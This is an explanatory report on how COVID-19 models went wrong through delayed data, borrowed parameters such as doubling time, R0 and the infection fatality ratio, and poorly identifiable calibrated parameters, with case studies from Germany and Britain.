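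The government tied restrictions to thresholds of 3, 6 and 9 for this rate and applied them to the first published figure without correction. That figure included more than 75% of the final count in Bremen but less than 50% in Saxony. A first figure of 3 therefore meant a final rate below 4 in Bremen but above 6, the second threshold, in Saxony.

Most of the methods removed about 80% of the error in the uncorrected figures, and the best removed about 90%. The score penalised both wide ranges and outcomes that fell outside them. The German rules used uncorrected figures, so the gain was practical, although such figures are easy to improve on. For the most recent days, the average of all the methods did best.

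The stated ranges were less reliable. Nearly all were too narrow, and most methods gave slightly low estimates, largely because the teams had assumed no reports would arrive after about 40 days. When one team later reran its method with an 80-day limit, its results improved. The two teams that based their ranges on their own past errors came closest to the right coverage.

The nowcasts were least accurate when there were sudden changes. Hospitals in Saxony were overwhelmed in mid-November 2021 and fell behind with their reports, so the nowcasts there were much too low. The same thing happened across Germany after the Easter holiday. In Bremen the nowcasts were too high because officials later deleted faulty entries. The best method predicted admissions from confirmed cases, and its estimates were too high in January 2022 as the milder Omicron variant took over.

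Plank and colleagues report that New Zealand officials also revised admission counts both up and down, adding some admissions late and reclassifying others as unrelated to COVID-19. The modellers could not know in advance how large these revisions would be.

### Why the doubling time matters twice

Patients admitted to hospital caught the virus about 10 days earlier, so even a perfect nowcast of admissions lags infections by that long. Estimating current infections means projecting forward over that period, and the result depends heavily on the assumed doubling time.

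With Edmunds's delay of 12 days, today's reports reflect infections that occurred 12 days ago. If there were 100 infections that day and infections double every three days, there have been four doublings since, and there are about 1,600 new infections today. If they double every five days, there have been 2.4 doublings and there are about 530. The climate scientist James Annan makes this comparison in *Vallance vs Vallance vs SAGE* (2023). With five-day doubling, the epidemic would take another eight days to reach 1,600. A government that assumed five days and then discovers the figure is three therefore has eight fewer days to prepare than it thought.

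The error grows further in the forecast. Another 12 days ahead, the same reported cases give 25,600 infections a day if infections double every three days and about 2,800 if they double every five days, a ninefold difference.

### Britain's estimate in March 2020

On 12 March 2020 Patrick Vallance, the British government's chief scientific adviser, told the public that the country was "maybe four weeks or so behind" Italy. Two days earlier, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which he co-chaired, had put the gap at four to five weeks. *The UK Was Never Four Weeks Behind Italy*, by the mathematical biologist Kit Yates, traces these estimates to the assumed doubling time. On 14 March Britain reported 10 deaths and Italy 285. Going from 10 to 285 takes 4.8 doublings, which is 29 days if deaths double every six days and about 14 if they double every three. Britain reported 260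 deaths on 28 March, 14 days later.

Official estimates stayed near the slower figure for several more days. On 16 March the prime minister, Boris Johnson, said cases could double every five or six days. *Report 9*, published the same day, implied a doubling time of just over five days. SAGE's minutes of 18 March still gave five to seven days.

Published case counts already suggested faster growth. Britain reported 64 new cases on 8 March and 342 on 14 March, a doubling time of 2.5 days. Yates accepts that this rough check depends on the days chosen. It could also mislead if testing was expanding at the time.

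Better evidence comes from Pellis and colleagues, who fitted growth curves to confirmed cases in every European country with more than 1,000 cases by 27 March, using nine days of data from early in each outbreak. Doubling times ranged from 2.2 to 4.3 days and averaged just under three. Expanded testing could exaggerate growth in one country for a few days, but it is hard to see how it would do so across most of Europe at once. Italian hospital and intensive care figures, which depend much less on testing policy, were doubling every two to three days.

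Members of the team presented an early version of this work to the government's modelling group, SPI-M, on 20 March. Public Health England's modellers brought a separate analysis to the same meeting and had also found a doubling time of three days. The group's statement that day, *Consensus view on Covid-19* (SPI-M-O, 2020), said intensive care cases were doubling every three to five days. The group expected London to run out of intensive care capacity by the end of the month, even if new measures began at once. It also said the reproduction number was probably above the 2.4 used in earlier modelling and might be above 3.

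The modellers cautioned that critical cases could be rising faster than infections in the population if the virus was spreading inside hospitals. They said they could not usefully model the effect of further restrictions, because they knew too little about the current epidemic or the measures already in force. Any new measure would take two to three weeks to affect intensive care admissions, and a doubling time of three days produces a 25-fold increase in two weeks.

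The UK government closed pubs and restaurants on 20 March 2020. On 23 March, Pellis and colleagues told SPI-M that a measure's effect would take at least nine days to appear in the case data. Confirmed cases could grow eightfold in that time, so if the government waited to see the effect of the closures, hospitals would probably run out of beds. Johnson announced a national lockdown that evening.

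Two kinds of evidence support a delay of about nine days between infection and report. The stronger is the sum of the incubation period and the time from symptoms to hospital, which was at least nine days in every place studied except Singapore. This calculation does not depend on how well any measure worked. The weaker evidence comes from Britain, where confirmed cases kept growing at the same rate for about nine days after 13 March, when the government asked people with symptoms to isolate. That measure was mild, and stronger advice followed on 16 March, so the later slowdown may have had little to do with the first request.

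### Why the estimate was wrong

Vallance later told MPs that SPI-M had seen the three-day doubling time in mid-March, and that SAGE had then advised bringing in the remaining measures as soon as possible. This is hard to reconcile with the minutes of 18 March. Pellis and colleagues, who were at the meeting on 20 March, say that SAGE revised its estimate afterwards.

Briefly's *UK Covid-19 pandemic surveillance was weeks out of date*, a summary of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's findings, reports that confirmed cases could take up to three weeks to reach the health database. The Department of Health and Social Care also blamed limited data, in a statement that Research Professional News quoted in June 2020. Such delays help explain why officials underestimated the size of the epidemic. They do much less to explain the mistaken doubling time, because a stable delay leaves the growth rate unchanged.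 For three-day doubling to look like five-day doubling, the delay would have to lengthen by 0.4 days every day, or nearly three days a week. However, delays did leave the modellers with fewer days of British data to fit, and small early counts are noisy.

Figures borrowed from China seem more important. Pellis and colleagues found that Chinese estimates of a six- to seven-day doubling time dominated the early literature. These estimates were wrong for Britain, though they may have been right for Wuhan, since the correction for changing case definitions described earlier gave China a doubling time of seven days or more. Some researchers had found faster growth in Chinese data as early as January, but several of the shorter estimates appeared only as preprints, while the longer ones came from well-known groups and leading journals.

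The way SPI-M combined its members' estimates may have kept the longer doubling-time estimate in place. Yates says several groups had fitted models to British data and found doubling times of around three days, but their results never became the consensus. Members told him that some groups had more influence than others. This second-hand account from unnamed members isn't conclusive, but it is consistent with how quickly the estimate changed once two independent analyses reached the same meeting. SPI-M later combined its models statistically, which limited the influence of any one model's biases, according to a technical report published by the UK government.

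Neil Ferguson, who led the work on *Report 9*, told MPs in June 2020 that infections had been doubling every three to four days before the lockdown. At that rate, infections grow three- to fivefold in a week. Ferguson estimated that locking down a week earlier would have at least halved the number of deaths.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report of November 2025 similarly found that government scientists underestimated how quickly the virus was spreading, according to the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*. Containment had failed by 12 March, but the experts did not advise a change because they did not know how widely the virus had spread, reports Hugh Pym, the BBC's health editor. The Inquiry also criticised Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, for wanting to wait until the World Health Organization accepted that there was a pandemic, so faster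 data might not have been enough to change the advice.

### An old projection in October 2020

Model results go out of date too. On 31 October 2020, as Johnson prepared to announce a second lockdown for England, Vallance and Whitty publicly presented several projections of winter deaths. The highest, from Public Health England and the University of Cambridge, passed 4,000 deaths a day.

Howdon and Heneghan (2020), in *SAGE models overestimation of deaths*, could already check the projections because they were at least three weeks old. The highest curve gave about 1,000 deaths for 1 November, when the actual average was just over 200. Howdon and Heneghan read the projections from three other groups off the published graph as about 486, 266 and 234. Cambridge modellers had been lowering their regular estimates. On 12 October they projected 588 deaths for 30 October, on 21 October they projected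 324 for 31 October, and on 28 October they projected 241 for 5 November.

Vallance defended the curves as scenarios to MPs on 3 November (transcript in House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *UK Science, Research and Technology Capability and Influence in Global Disease Outbreaks*, 2020). He said the groups had assumed a reproduction number between 1.3 and 1.5 to help prepare a reasonable worst case for the winter, and that he considered the six-week projections more reliable. But calling the highest curve a scenario does not excuse its nearly fivefold error for 1 November, because policy changes cannot account for most of it. The lockdown had not started, and the local restrictions introduced in mid-October had had little time to affect deaths.

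Officials also found an error in the six-week projections and cut the upper limit for daily deaths by a third, to 1,010 by 8 December, according to City AM's *Government backtracks on Covid death charts used to justify lockdown*.

Hospital figures gave a reason to act that did not rely on any of these curves. Whitty told the same committee that English hospitals had 536 COVID-19 patients on 7 September, more than 2,500 at the start of October and over 10,000 by 3 November. The number had doubled about every two weeks, and many of the people who would need beds later in November had already caught the virus.

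The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in Britain, objected to how the government had presented its evidence. In a letter published by the UK Parliament, it asked governments to publish the sources of any data they use in public, the outputs, methods and main assumptions of any model they refer to, and the data behind important decisions. Its *Why trust and transparency are vital in a pandemic* (2020) reports that the sources for the slides of 31 October came out three days late and that the assumptions behind the worst-case scenario had not been shared openly. In his reply, *Transparency of data and information related to COVID-19*, Vallance (2020) agreed that timely publication was important. If the date and assumptions had appeared with the graph, anyone could have compared the highest curve with that week's deaths.

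### What faster data are worth

van Heusden, Stewart and colleagues (2023), in *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions*, simulated how much a government gains from shorter delays. They used a compartmental model of British Columbia and a rule that tightened or relaxed restrictions according to the latest measurements. The rule responded both to the current gap between measured infections and a target and to the gap accumulated over time.

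One simulation of an outbreak that began with 100 exposed people compared hospital data, which arrived 14 days late, with data from rapid public testing, which arrived two days late. With the faster data, the simulated government caught the outbreak earlier, which reduced the total burden of infection by 80%, from 2,022 to 406, and the average level of restrictions by 6.7%.

The 80% figure is not a forecast for a real country, partly because the comparison combines fresher data with a more forceful policy. The rule for the faster data reacted more strongly, which is reasonable because a strong reaction to old information can make infections swing up and down. The model also assumes that surveillance always finds the same fraction of infections and that the government can adjust restrictions smoothly. Slow decisions can cancel the benefit of fast data. Reviewing restrictions every week or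 two worked about as well as reviewing them daily, but reviewing them every four weeks caused oscillations.

The rule controlled infections even when the model had large errors. In another test, van Heusden and colleagues ran 400 simulations with reproduction numbers from 1.04 to 5.18 and hospital delays from 4 to 28 days. With a fixed policy, infections passed 13,500 in 40% of the simulations. When restrictions responded to hospital data, infections after the first two months stayed below 550 in every simulation.

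Wastewater can give earlier warning than hospital records, but laboratories take time to collect and test the samples. *EpiFlow* (Adiga, Chou and colleagues, 2026) used samples from 36 treatment plants to forecast COVID-19 admissions in Virginia between October 2021 and December 2023. During surges, the wastewater signal mostly led admissions by one to two weeks, but reports were sometimes one to two weeks late, which could eliminate the lead.

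To measure the effect of reporting delays, Adiga and colleagues withheld the latest one or two weeks of wastewater data from their model. The forecasts got worse but still beat a standard model that used only past hospital admissions. Even with no delay, the forecasts' 95% ranges were far too narrow during surges. At four weeks ahead, they contained the actual number of admissions 66% of the time, compared with 43% for the standard model.

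## Parameter values taken from other studies and places

Modellers need to know how long an infected person takes to become infectious and what share of infected people die, which case counts do not show even when they are prompt and complete. Researchers estimate these values by following individual patients, but in the first weeks of an outbreak they have few to follow. Modellers therefore borrow values from related viruses, from countries hit earlier or from closed groups such as the passengers of a cruise ship.

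In January 2020 nobody had published a latent period for the new virus. *Novel coronavirus 2019-nCoV (COVID-19)* (Read, Bridgen and colleagues, 2021), which first appeared as a preprint that month, modelled the epidemic in Wuhan and other Chinese cities. It assumed a latent period of four days, based on the incubation period of a related coronavirus, and estimated R0 at 3.11 (95% interval 2.39 to 4.13). Later studies put the new virus's average incubation period at about five days, close to the borrowed figure, but the latent period is shorter because people can pass on the virus before they have symptoms. Assuming a longer latent period gives a higher R0. With the growth rate and infectious period implied by the paper's results, a latent period of three days gives an R0 of about 2.7, and one of 5.2 days gives about 3.6.

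Some parameter values can be reused across studies and places more reliably than others. The incubation period depends mostly on the virus and the human body. The infectious period in a model effectively ends when a patient stops meeting people, so it also depends on how quickly people isolate. Read and colleagues estimated the infectious period at 1.6 days, whereas a study they cite gave an average of 14 days for Chinese cases. Using 14 days in their model with the same growth rate would give an R0 above 10.

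### How R0 depends on the generation interval

In the SEIR model, as shown earlier, R0 = (1 + r × latent period) × (1 + r × infectious period). When infections double every three days, the earlier examples' latent period of three days and infectious period of four days give an R0 of about 3.3, while periods of five days each give about 4.6. To stop the epidemic growing, a government has to prevent a share 1 − 1/R0 of transmission. With the same case data, that share is 69% for the shorter periods and 78% for the longer ones.

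A more general formula needs no particular set of compartments. Let g(τ) be the distribution of the generation interval, so that it gives the share of a person's onward infections that happen τ days after their own. Today's new infections come from people infected on earlier days:

$$i(t) = R_0\int_0^\infty i(t-\tau)\,g(\tau)\,d\tau$$

If infections grow at rate r, then i(t − τ) equals i(t)e^(−rτ). Dividing both sides by R0 × i(t) gives

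$$\frac{1}{R_0} = \int_0^\infty e^{-r\tau}g(\tau)\,d\tau$$

Park, Bolker and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling early-outbreak estimates of the basic reproductive number and its uncertainty*, approximate g with a gamma distribution, a flexible bell-like curve for positive numbers. The integral then becomes

$$R_0 = (1 + \kappa r G)^{1/\kappa}$$

where G is the average generation interval and κ measures its spread (the variance divided by the square of the average). When κ is 0.5, this is the SEIR relation with equal latent and infectious periods. When κ is 1, it reduces to 1 + rG. As κ approaches zero, meaning that everyone infects others after exactly the same delay, it approaches e^(rG).

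R0 depends a good deal on the spread of the interval, measured by κ. With growth of 0.17 per day and an average interval of 8.5 days, R0 is 2.4 if κ is 1, 3.0 if κ is 0.5 and 4.2 if κ is zero. A wide spread includes some very quick infections, which drive growth, so each person needs to infect fewer others for the epidemic to grow at the same rate.

### Seven estimates of one outbreak

Park and colleagues used this formula to compare seven estimates of R0 that research teams posted online between 23 and 26 January 2020. The teams relied on similar data, mostly cases from Wuhan, but their central estimates ranged from 2.2 to 5.47. They assumed average generation intervals of 6 to 14 days and values of κ from 0 to 1, and none allowed for uncertainty in κ.

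One team estimated R0 at 2.0 to 3.1. It fixed the growth rate at 0.114 per day and κ at zero, so the whole range came from varying the assumed interval from 6 to 10 days. When Park and colleagues replaced the fixed growth rate with their own pooled estimate, the same method gave an R0 of 3.9, with a range of 2.3 to 8.8.

Pooling all seven studies gave an R0 of 3.0 (95% interval 2.1 to 4.6), a range wider than in all but one of the studies. The growth rate contributed most of the uncertainty. The spread of the generation interval also mattered, but uncertainty about its average added little. This ranking would change as an epidemic went on, because more case data would reduce uncertainty about the growth rate much more than about the generation interval. The pooled range is probably still too narrow, because the pooling treats seven analyses of much the same cases as separate evidence.

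The outlying R0 estimate of 5.47 had less to do with the assumed interval between one patient's symptoms and those of the person they infect. It fell to 3.30 when the same study assumed that the share of cases reported had doubled between 17 and 20 January. Sanche, Lin and colleagues (2020) argued in *High Contagiousness and Rapid Spread of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2* that most early estimates were too low. They used travel and infection data to put Wuhan's early doubling time at 2.3 to 3.3 days, instead of the 6 to 7 days in initial reports. With an assumed interval of 6 to 9 days, this gave an R0 of 5.7. Stopping growth would then require preventing 82% of transmission, compared with 55 to 63% under the initial estimates of 2.2 to 2.7.

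An R0 taken from another study is safe to use only with the generation interval that study assumed. Suppose a modeller takes an R0 of 3.0 from a study that assumed an average interval of 8.5 days and puts it into a model with an interval of five days. With κ at 0.5, simulated infections double every 2.4 days instead of every four. After 30 days of unchecked growth, the model has about 37 times as many infections as it would with the 8.5-day interval.

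Comparing R0 between places can mislead for the same reason. A later study of 11 European countries put R0 at about 3.8, which seems broadly in line with the Chinese estimates, but it assumed an average generation interval of 6.5 days. Park and colleagues calculate that this combination implies infections grew by 0.27 per day, against 0.17 in China. *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* notes that estimating a growth rate from case counts requires no assumption about the generation interval. Growth rates are therefore easier to compare across countries, but it still isn't safe to apply one country's rate to another, as British advisers found when they relied on Chinese doubling times.

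The generation interval is hard to measure because contact tracers usually start from a new patient and look for the person who infected them. In a growing epidemic, most infected people caught the virus recently, so tracers find too many short intervals. If the true average is 8.5 days, κ is 0.5 and growth is 0.17 per day, they will observe an average of about 4.9 days. A modeller who uses that figure without correction gets an R0 of 2.0 instead of 3.0. Champredon and Dushoff (2015) described this problem before the pandemic in *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission*. The structure of people's contacts can also make observed intervals differ from those the formula needs, according to *Network structure induced bias in estimates of intrinsic generation times*.

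### Two opposite errors in the fatality ratio

Modellers project deaths by multiplying infections by the infection fatality ratio (IFR), so uncertainty in a borrowed IFR makes the projected deaths proportionally uncertain. Verity, Okell and colleagues (2020), in *Estimates of the severity of coronavirus disease 2019*, estimated an IFR of 0.66% for China, with a 95% interval of 0.39 to 1.33%. In a country of 60 million where 80% of people catch the virus, an IFR of 0.66% would mean about 317,000 deaths, with a range of 187,000 to 638,000 across the interval.

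Dividing recorded deaths by recorded cases can misstate the infection fatality rate in either direction. The delay between infection and death lowers the ratio while the epidemic is growing, but surveillance misses mild infections, which raises it.

Both errors can be large. Verity and colleagues estimated that patients who died did so an average of 17.8 days after their first symptoms, and that early cases grew by 0.14 per day. At that rate, only about 13% of the eventual deaths among people who have fallen ill have happened. If surveillance found every death but only a tenth of infections, and the true IFR were 0.66%, deaths divided by cases would come to about 0.9%. That figure looks roughly right only because the two errors largely cancel. Once the epidemic ends and the remaining patients have died or recovered, the same calculation gives 6.6%.

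Verity and colleagues corrected the Chinese fatality ratio in stages. The ratio of deaths to laboratory-confirmed cases was 2.29%. Adding patients diagnosed without a laboratory test and allowing for deaths still to come raised it to 3.67%. They then estimated how many cases surveillance had missed, which lowered the ratio to 1.38%. This estimate assumed that people of all ages were equally likely to catch the virus and that surveillance outside Wuhan had found every case among people in their fifties. Finally, they used tests of foreigners flown home from Wuhan to account for infections that symptom-based surveillance would miss, which gave a ratio of 0.66%.

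That last step rests on six positive results among 689 passengers. The 95% interval for the share infected was 0.32 to 1.9%, a sixfold range. Thompson, Imai and colleagues (2020) later assembled data from 17 flights on which everyone was tested on arrival, in *SARS-CoV-2 infection prevalence on repatriation flights from Wuhan City, China*. They found 13 infections among 2,433 people, but many of those flights left well after the epidemic's peak, so the extra passengers added little information about how common infection had been in late January. Thompson and colleagues treat the passengers' infection rate as a lower bound for Wuhan's, partly because officials may have stopped people with symptoms from boarding. If Wuhan's rate was higher than the passengers', the IFR was lower than estimated.

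A swab test also detects an infection for only a limited time, and modellers had to guess how long. *The Rate of Underascertainment of Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV) Infection* used data on 565 Japanese evacuees and estimated an IFR of 0.3 to 0.6%. It assumed a detection window of 7.5 days, a figure taken from an estimate of the time between one patient developing symptoms and the next. A longer window would mean fewer new infections for each positive test, and so a higher IFR.

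### The Diamond Princess

The cruise ship *Diamond Princess*, which Japan quarantined in February 2020, was close to a natural experiment because the authorities tested most of the 3,711 people on board, whether or not they had symptoms. In *Estimating the infection and case fatality ratio for coronavirus disease (COVID-19)*, Russell, Hellewell and colleagues (2020) estimated an infection fatality ratio (IFR) of 1.3% for the ship (95% interval 0.38 to 3.6%) after allowing for late deaths.

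The average age on board was 58, so this figure could not be applied directly to a whole country. Using Chinese case fatality figures for each age group, Russell and colleagues calculated that about 15 of the ship's 301 patients with symptoms would be expected to die, or 5%. Their own estimate for those patients was 2.6%, about half as much. They therefore halved China's overall case fatality figure of 2.3% and, after allowing for infections without symptoms, estimated China's IFR at about 0.6%.

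This looks like good support for the 0.66% from the repatriation flights, but fewer people died on the ship than Verity and colleagues' age-specific estimates predicted. They expected 2.8% of infected people on board to have died by 25 March, but only 1.4% had (ten of 712, with an interval of 0.7 to 2.6%). They suggest that the flights may have missed some mild infections, or that passengers received better care than most patients. People fit enough for a long cruise may also be healthier than others of their age. With only ten deaths, it is hard to tell whether these factors or chance explain the difference.

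### Age and the move to another country

Verity and colleagues found an enormous difference in risk between young and old:

| Age | Estimated IFR in China | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 0.0016% | 0.0002–0.025% |
| 20–29 | 0.031% | 0.014–0.092% |
| 40–49 | 0.16% | 0.08–0.32% |
| 60–69 | 1.9% | 1.1–3.9% |
| 80 and over | 7.8% | 3.8–13.3% |

An overall infection fatality ratio (IFR) therefore depends on the population as well as the virus. Verity and colleagues estimated that the virus kills 0.145% of infected people under 60 and 3.28% of those aged 60 or over. If all ages are equally likely to be infected, these rates give an IFR of 0.30% in a country where 5% of people are 60 or over, and 0.93% where 25% are. The IFR also depends on how infection rates vary by age. *Using Early Data to Estimate the Actual Infection Fatality Ratio from COVID-19* reports that adjusting for this variation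 turned China's 0.66% into 0.9% for Britain.

Later work supports the steep rise with age. *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* (Goldwasser, 2026) cites American rates below 0.01% for children and roughly 15% for people over 85. It also cites an overall IFR of about 0.5%, but that figure covers the whole pandemic, including vaccinated people and milder variants, so it cannot show whether 0.9% was right for an unvaccinated country in March 2020.

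### Seven deaths in Gangelt

Antibody surveys seemed to offer a more direct way to estimate the infection fatality rate (IFR). Carnival festivities in February 2020 caused a large outbreak in Gangelt, a German community of 12,597 people. Streeck, Schulte and colleagues (2020, *Infection fatality rate of SARS-CoV2 in a super-spreading event in Germany*) tested residents for antibodies and current infection between 30 March and 6 April. They estimated that 15.5% of the 919 people with usable results had caught the virus, which implies 1,956 infections in the whole community. Seven infected residents had died, giving an IFR of 0.36%.

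The published IFR interval of 0.29–0.45% accounts for uncertainty in the number of infections but not for chance variation in the number of deaths, of which there were seven. When Streeck and colleagues included that variation, the interval widened to 0.17–0.77%. The estimate also depends on how well the participants represented Gangelt. A smaller share of them had already tested positive than in the community as a whole, and correcting for this raised the infection rate to 20% and lowered the IFR to 0.28%.

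The timing of the death count, by contrast, lowers the estimated IFR. Reported cases had peaked around 13 March, so some patients who would die were still alive when the count ended. After questions about whether the original study had missed deaths, Richter, Liebl and colleagues (2023) checked the death certificates in *Analysis of fatality impact and seroprevalence surveys in a community*. Between March and October 2020, 18 residents died after testing positive, ten of them in March and April. Dividing those ten deaths by the original study's 1,956 infections gives an IFR of 0.51%.

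However, Richter and colleagues, without access to full medical records, attributed six of the 18 deaths to causes other than COVID-19. Streeck helped classify the deaths, so this was not an independent audit of his earlier study. The original estimate of 0.36% was probably somewhat low because the study stopped counting deaths too soon, but seven deaths were too few to support a precise figure for Germany, let alone for other countries.

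### High and low global estimates

*Infection fatality rate of COVID-19 inferred from seroprevalence data* (Ioannidis, 2020) combined 82 antibody estimates, including the one from Gangelt. The median IFR across 51 locations was 0.27%, or 0.23% after a correction for antibody types that some surveys did not measure. Estimates from individual studies ranged from zero to 1.63%. Other teams built their own syntheses, some with complex statistical models. *Inferring the COVID-19 infection fatality rate in the community-dwelling population* calls the question "rather controversial" because counts of both deaths and infections have many biases.

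The dispute is partly about what to average. Ioannidis took the median across locations so that places with many deaths, which attracted more studies, would not dominate. The median reasonably describes a typical location in the sample, but it gives a small place with few deaths as much weight as a large country. In locations with more than 500 deaths per million people, his median infection fatality rate was 0.57%. A worldwide figure of 0.23% is therefore compatible with a much higher rate in a European country with an old population, and a British modeller who used the worldwide figure would have projected far too few deaths.

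IFR estimates based on antibody data may also be too high or too low. Many studies used blood donors or clinic patients. Ioannidis argues that donors are healthier than average, so surveys of them may underestimate infections and make the IFR look too high. He makes a similar argument about surveys in badly hit places such as Gangelt. *COVID-19: Rethinking the Lockdown Groupthink* argues that even his estimates are too high, because surveys miss vulnerable people and antibodies fade. It also calculates an IFR of 0.15% by dividing the world's recorded deaths by the number of people infected, which it roughly estimates at 10% of the population. But many countries undercount deaths, which makes the IFR look too low.

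Ioannidis's correction for unmeasured antibodies is a smaller weakness. He raised the estimated infection rate by a tenth for each of two antibody types that a survey had not measured, and acknowledged that the right size of the correction was uncertain. His decision to count deaths only up to a week after each survey's midpoint may matter more, since the correct delay varies by place. Neither choice can explain the whole gap between 0.23% and 0.9%. Differences in age alone can produce a threefold gap, as the two imaginary countries above show.

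### Using borrowed values responsibly

Since most borrowed values are uncertain, a modeller should run the model with a range of them. For example, suppose a government believes that R0 is exactly 3.0 and cuts transmission by 67%, just enough to stop growth. If R0 is 4.6, the top of Park and colleagues' interval, R is still about 1.5 and the epidemic keeps growing. Stopping growth would take a cut of 78%.

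Wu and Fu (2026), in *Sensitivity Analysis and Optimization of Stochastic Epidemic Models under Parameter Uncertainty*, studied the effect of uncertain parameters in a simple SIR model with random transmission. When they averaged over many plausible parameter values, a small increase in vaccination or a small reduction in contacts prevented fewer infections than when they treated the values as known. Yet the policy with the lowest total cost, counting both infections and interventions, involved more vaccination and fewer contacts. The model is too simplified to determine how strict a real policy should be, but it shows that treating parameter values as known can make a policy look more reliable than it is.

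Readers also need to know where each value came from. Read and colleagues attribute their four-day latent period to SARS in their methods section, but to MERS, a different coronavirus, in their 2021 reflection. *Report 9* took its fatality assumptions from a paper by Verity and colleagues, then a preprint, and *Should infectious disease modelling research be subject to ethics review?* objects that the same team wrote both. Citing the team's own preprint gave ministers less independent support than it might have seemed to, although the overlap does not make the figure wrong, and Russell and colleagues reached a similar one at a different institution.

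Modellers should replace borrowed values as new evidence appears. Read and colleagues first reported an R0 of 3.8, with an interval of 3.6 to 4.0, then revised it within days to 3.11, with an interval more than four times as wide. Severity estimates need updating throughout a pandemic because treatment, vaccines and variants change how severe the disease is. Goldwasser cites global case fatality rates of 3.6% for the original virus, 2.0% for the Delta variant and 0.7% for Omicron.

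Updating a fatality rate with new data can also introduce errors. A common method divides today's deaths by hospital admissions a fixed number of days earlier. Suppose 10% of patients die, half of them 10 days after admission and half after 30, and an analyst uses the average delay of 20 days. If hospitals admitted 1,000 patients 30 days ago, but only 200 patients 20 days ago and another 200 patients 10 days ago, 60 patients die today. Dividing by the 200 admissions from 20 days ago gives a fatality rate of 30%, three times the true rate, because 50 of the 60 deaths are among patients admitted 30 days ago.

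Goldwasser found this pattern in American data from spring 2022. After the Omicron wave, the best available estimate of the death rate among hospital patients fell from about 15% to 9%, while the fixed-delay method's estimate rose towards 30%. He developed an alternative that spreads deaths over the full range of delays and lets the fatality rate change over time. In tests with real admissions and simulated deaths, its average error was about 55% lower than the fixed-delay method's.

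## Parameter values estimated from the first weeks of data

Modellers who distrust borrowed parameter values can estimate their own by finding values that make a simulation reproduce the local epidemic so far. In March 2020, most had only a few weeks of rising counts. That is enough to estimate a growth rate, but very different combinations of the other parameters can produce the same rising curve.

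### How calibration works

The simplest method is least squares. The modeller picks trial values for the parameters, runs the model, and measures the gap between the simulated and recorded counts on each day. The sum of the squared gaps is the score:

$$SS(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(y_t - m_t(\theta)\right)^2$$

Here y_t is the recorded count on day t, θ stands for the parameter values, and m_t(θ) is the count the model produces using θ. A computer program adjusts θ, usually in small steps, until the score stops falling. Squaring the gaps gives large counts most of the influence. Missing by 10% on a day with 1,000 cases adds 100 times as much to the score as missing by 10% on a day with 100. Some modellers therefore divide each gap by the simulated count. *A robust modeling framework to investigate transmissible diseases* does this when fitting its model to 16 Chilean datasets, using confirmed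 cases and a combined count of intensive care patients and deaths.

Bayesian inference produces a range of values instead of a single best one. The modeller first states how plausible each value seems before looking at the counts, which is the prior, P(θ). The likelihood, P(y | θ), is the probability of the recorded counts if θ were correct. Multiplying the two gives the posterior, up to a constant:

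$$P(\theta \mid y) \propto P(y \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

A close fit shows only that the chosen values could have produced the data, and narrow intervals around those values don't guarantee that they are realistic. In 2020, researchers fitted an SEIR model with an added group for deaths to Wuhan's official counts from 9 January to 9 February. The simulated curves matched well for each of the three combinations of counts they tried. But the 99% Bayesian intervals were narrow and put the average latent period between about 7 and 78 years, whereas the World Health Organization gave an incubation period of five to six days. Another way of calculating the intervals, which holds one parameter fixed and checks how much worse the best fit becomes, gave ranges wide enough to include realistic values.

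### Two epidemics with the same beginning

The simpler SIR model shows how this happens. The number of infectious people changes at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\beta S I}{N} - \gamma I$$

While S/N is still close to 1, this gives

$$I(t) \approx I_0\,e^{(\beta-\gamma)t}$$

The growth rate r is β − γ, the transmission rate minus the recovery rate. All pairs of β and γ with the same difference give the same early curve. The table compares two epidemics that both have a growth rate of 0.23 per day.

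| | Epidemic A | Epidemic B |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate β, per day | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Recovery rate γ, per day | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Average infectious period | 10 days | 5 days |
| Early doubling time | 3.0 days | 3.0 days |
| R0 = β/γ | 3.3 | 2.15 |
| Share of people infectious at the peak | 34% | 18% |
| Share infected by the end | 96% | 83% |
| After a 60% cut in transmission | Doubles every 22 days | Halves every 25 days |

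The peak follows from the same equations. Infections stop growing when the susceptible share falls to 1/R0, and if almost everyone was susceptible at the start, the share of people infectious at that moment is

$$i_{max} = 1 - \frac{1+\ln R_0}{R_0}$$

The difference between 34% and 18% matters less for hospitals than it seems to, because new infections at the peak are similar (3.4% of the population a day in epidemic A and 3.6% in B). More people are infectious at once in A because they stay infectious twice as long. The difference in the last row matters more, because cutting transmission by 60% ends epidemic B but only slows epidemic A, and a government cannot tell from the early counts which epidemic it has.

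The two curves eventually separate because people in B use up their susceptible contacts slightly sooner. But when 1% of the population is infectious, about three weeks before the peak, the curves still differ by only about 1.4%, much less than ordinary weekend dips in reporting.

Estimation is even harder when the share of new infections that surveillance records is unknown. If that share is p, recorded cases on day t are roughly pβI₀e^(rt). The analyst can estimate only the curve's height and its growth rate r, but there are four unknowns: p, β, γ and the starting number of infections, I₀. The analyst therefore cannot tell from the early curve how many people the virus has already infected.

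### Structural and practical identifiability

Mathematicians separate two reasons why a parameter may be impossible to pin down. A model is structurally identifiable if, with perfect and continuous data, only one set of parameter values could produce a given curve. Liyanage, Saucedo and colleagues (2025), in *A Tutorial on Structural Identifiability of Epidemic Models Using StructuralIdentifiability.jl*, write the condition as

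$$y(t,\theta) = y(t,\hat\theta) \;\Rightarrow\; \theta = \hat\theta$$

A parameter is practically identifiable if an analyst can estimate it from the limited, noisy data available. In the SIR example, β and γ are structurally identifiable if the population and starting conditions are known, because the two curves differ, but they are not practically identifiable in the first weeks, when nobody could measure that difference.

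Fitting an SEIR model can give the wrong parameter values even with perfect data. Campillo-Funollet and Van Yperen (2026), in *Comprehensive identifiability analysis and reliable parameter estimation for an SEIR model*, show that if modellers observe only the number of infectious people, they can swap the latent and infectious periods and still get exactly the same curve by changing the starting numbers of susceptible and exposed people. They generated 50 daily values without noise from a model with a latent period of 3.3 days and an infectious period of 10, then ran a standard least-squares program from a million starting guesses. About 80% of the guesses led to the wrong answer, a latent period of 10 days and an infectious period of 3.3.

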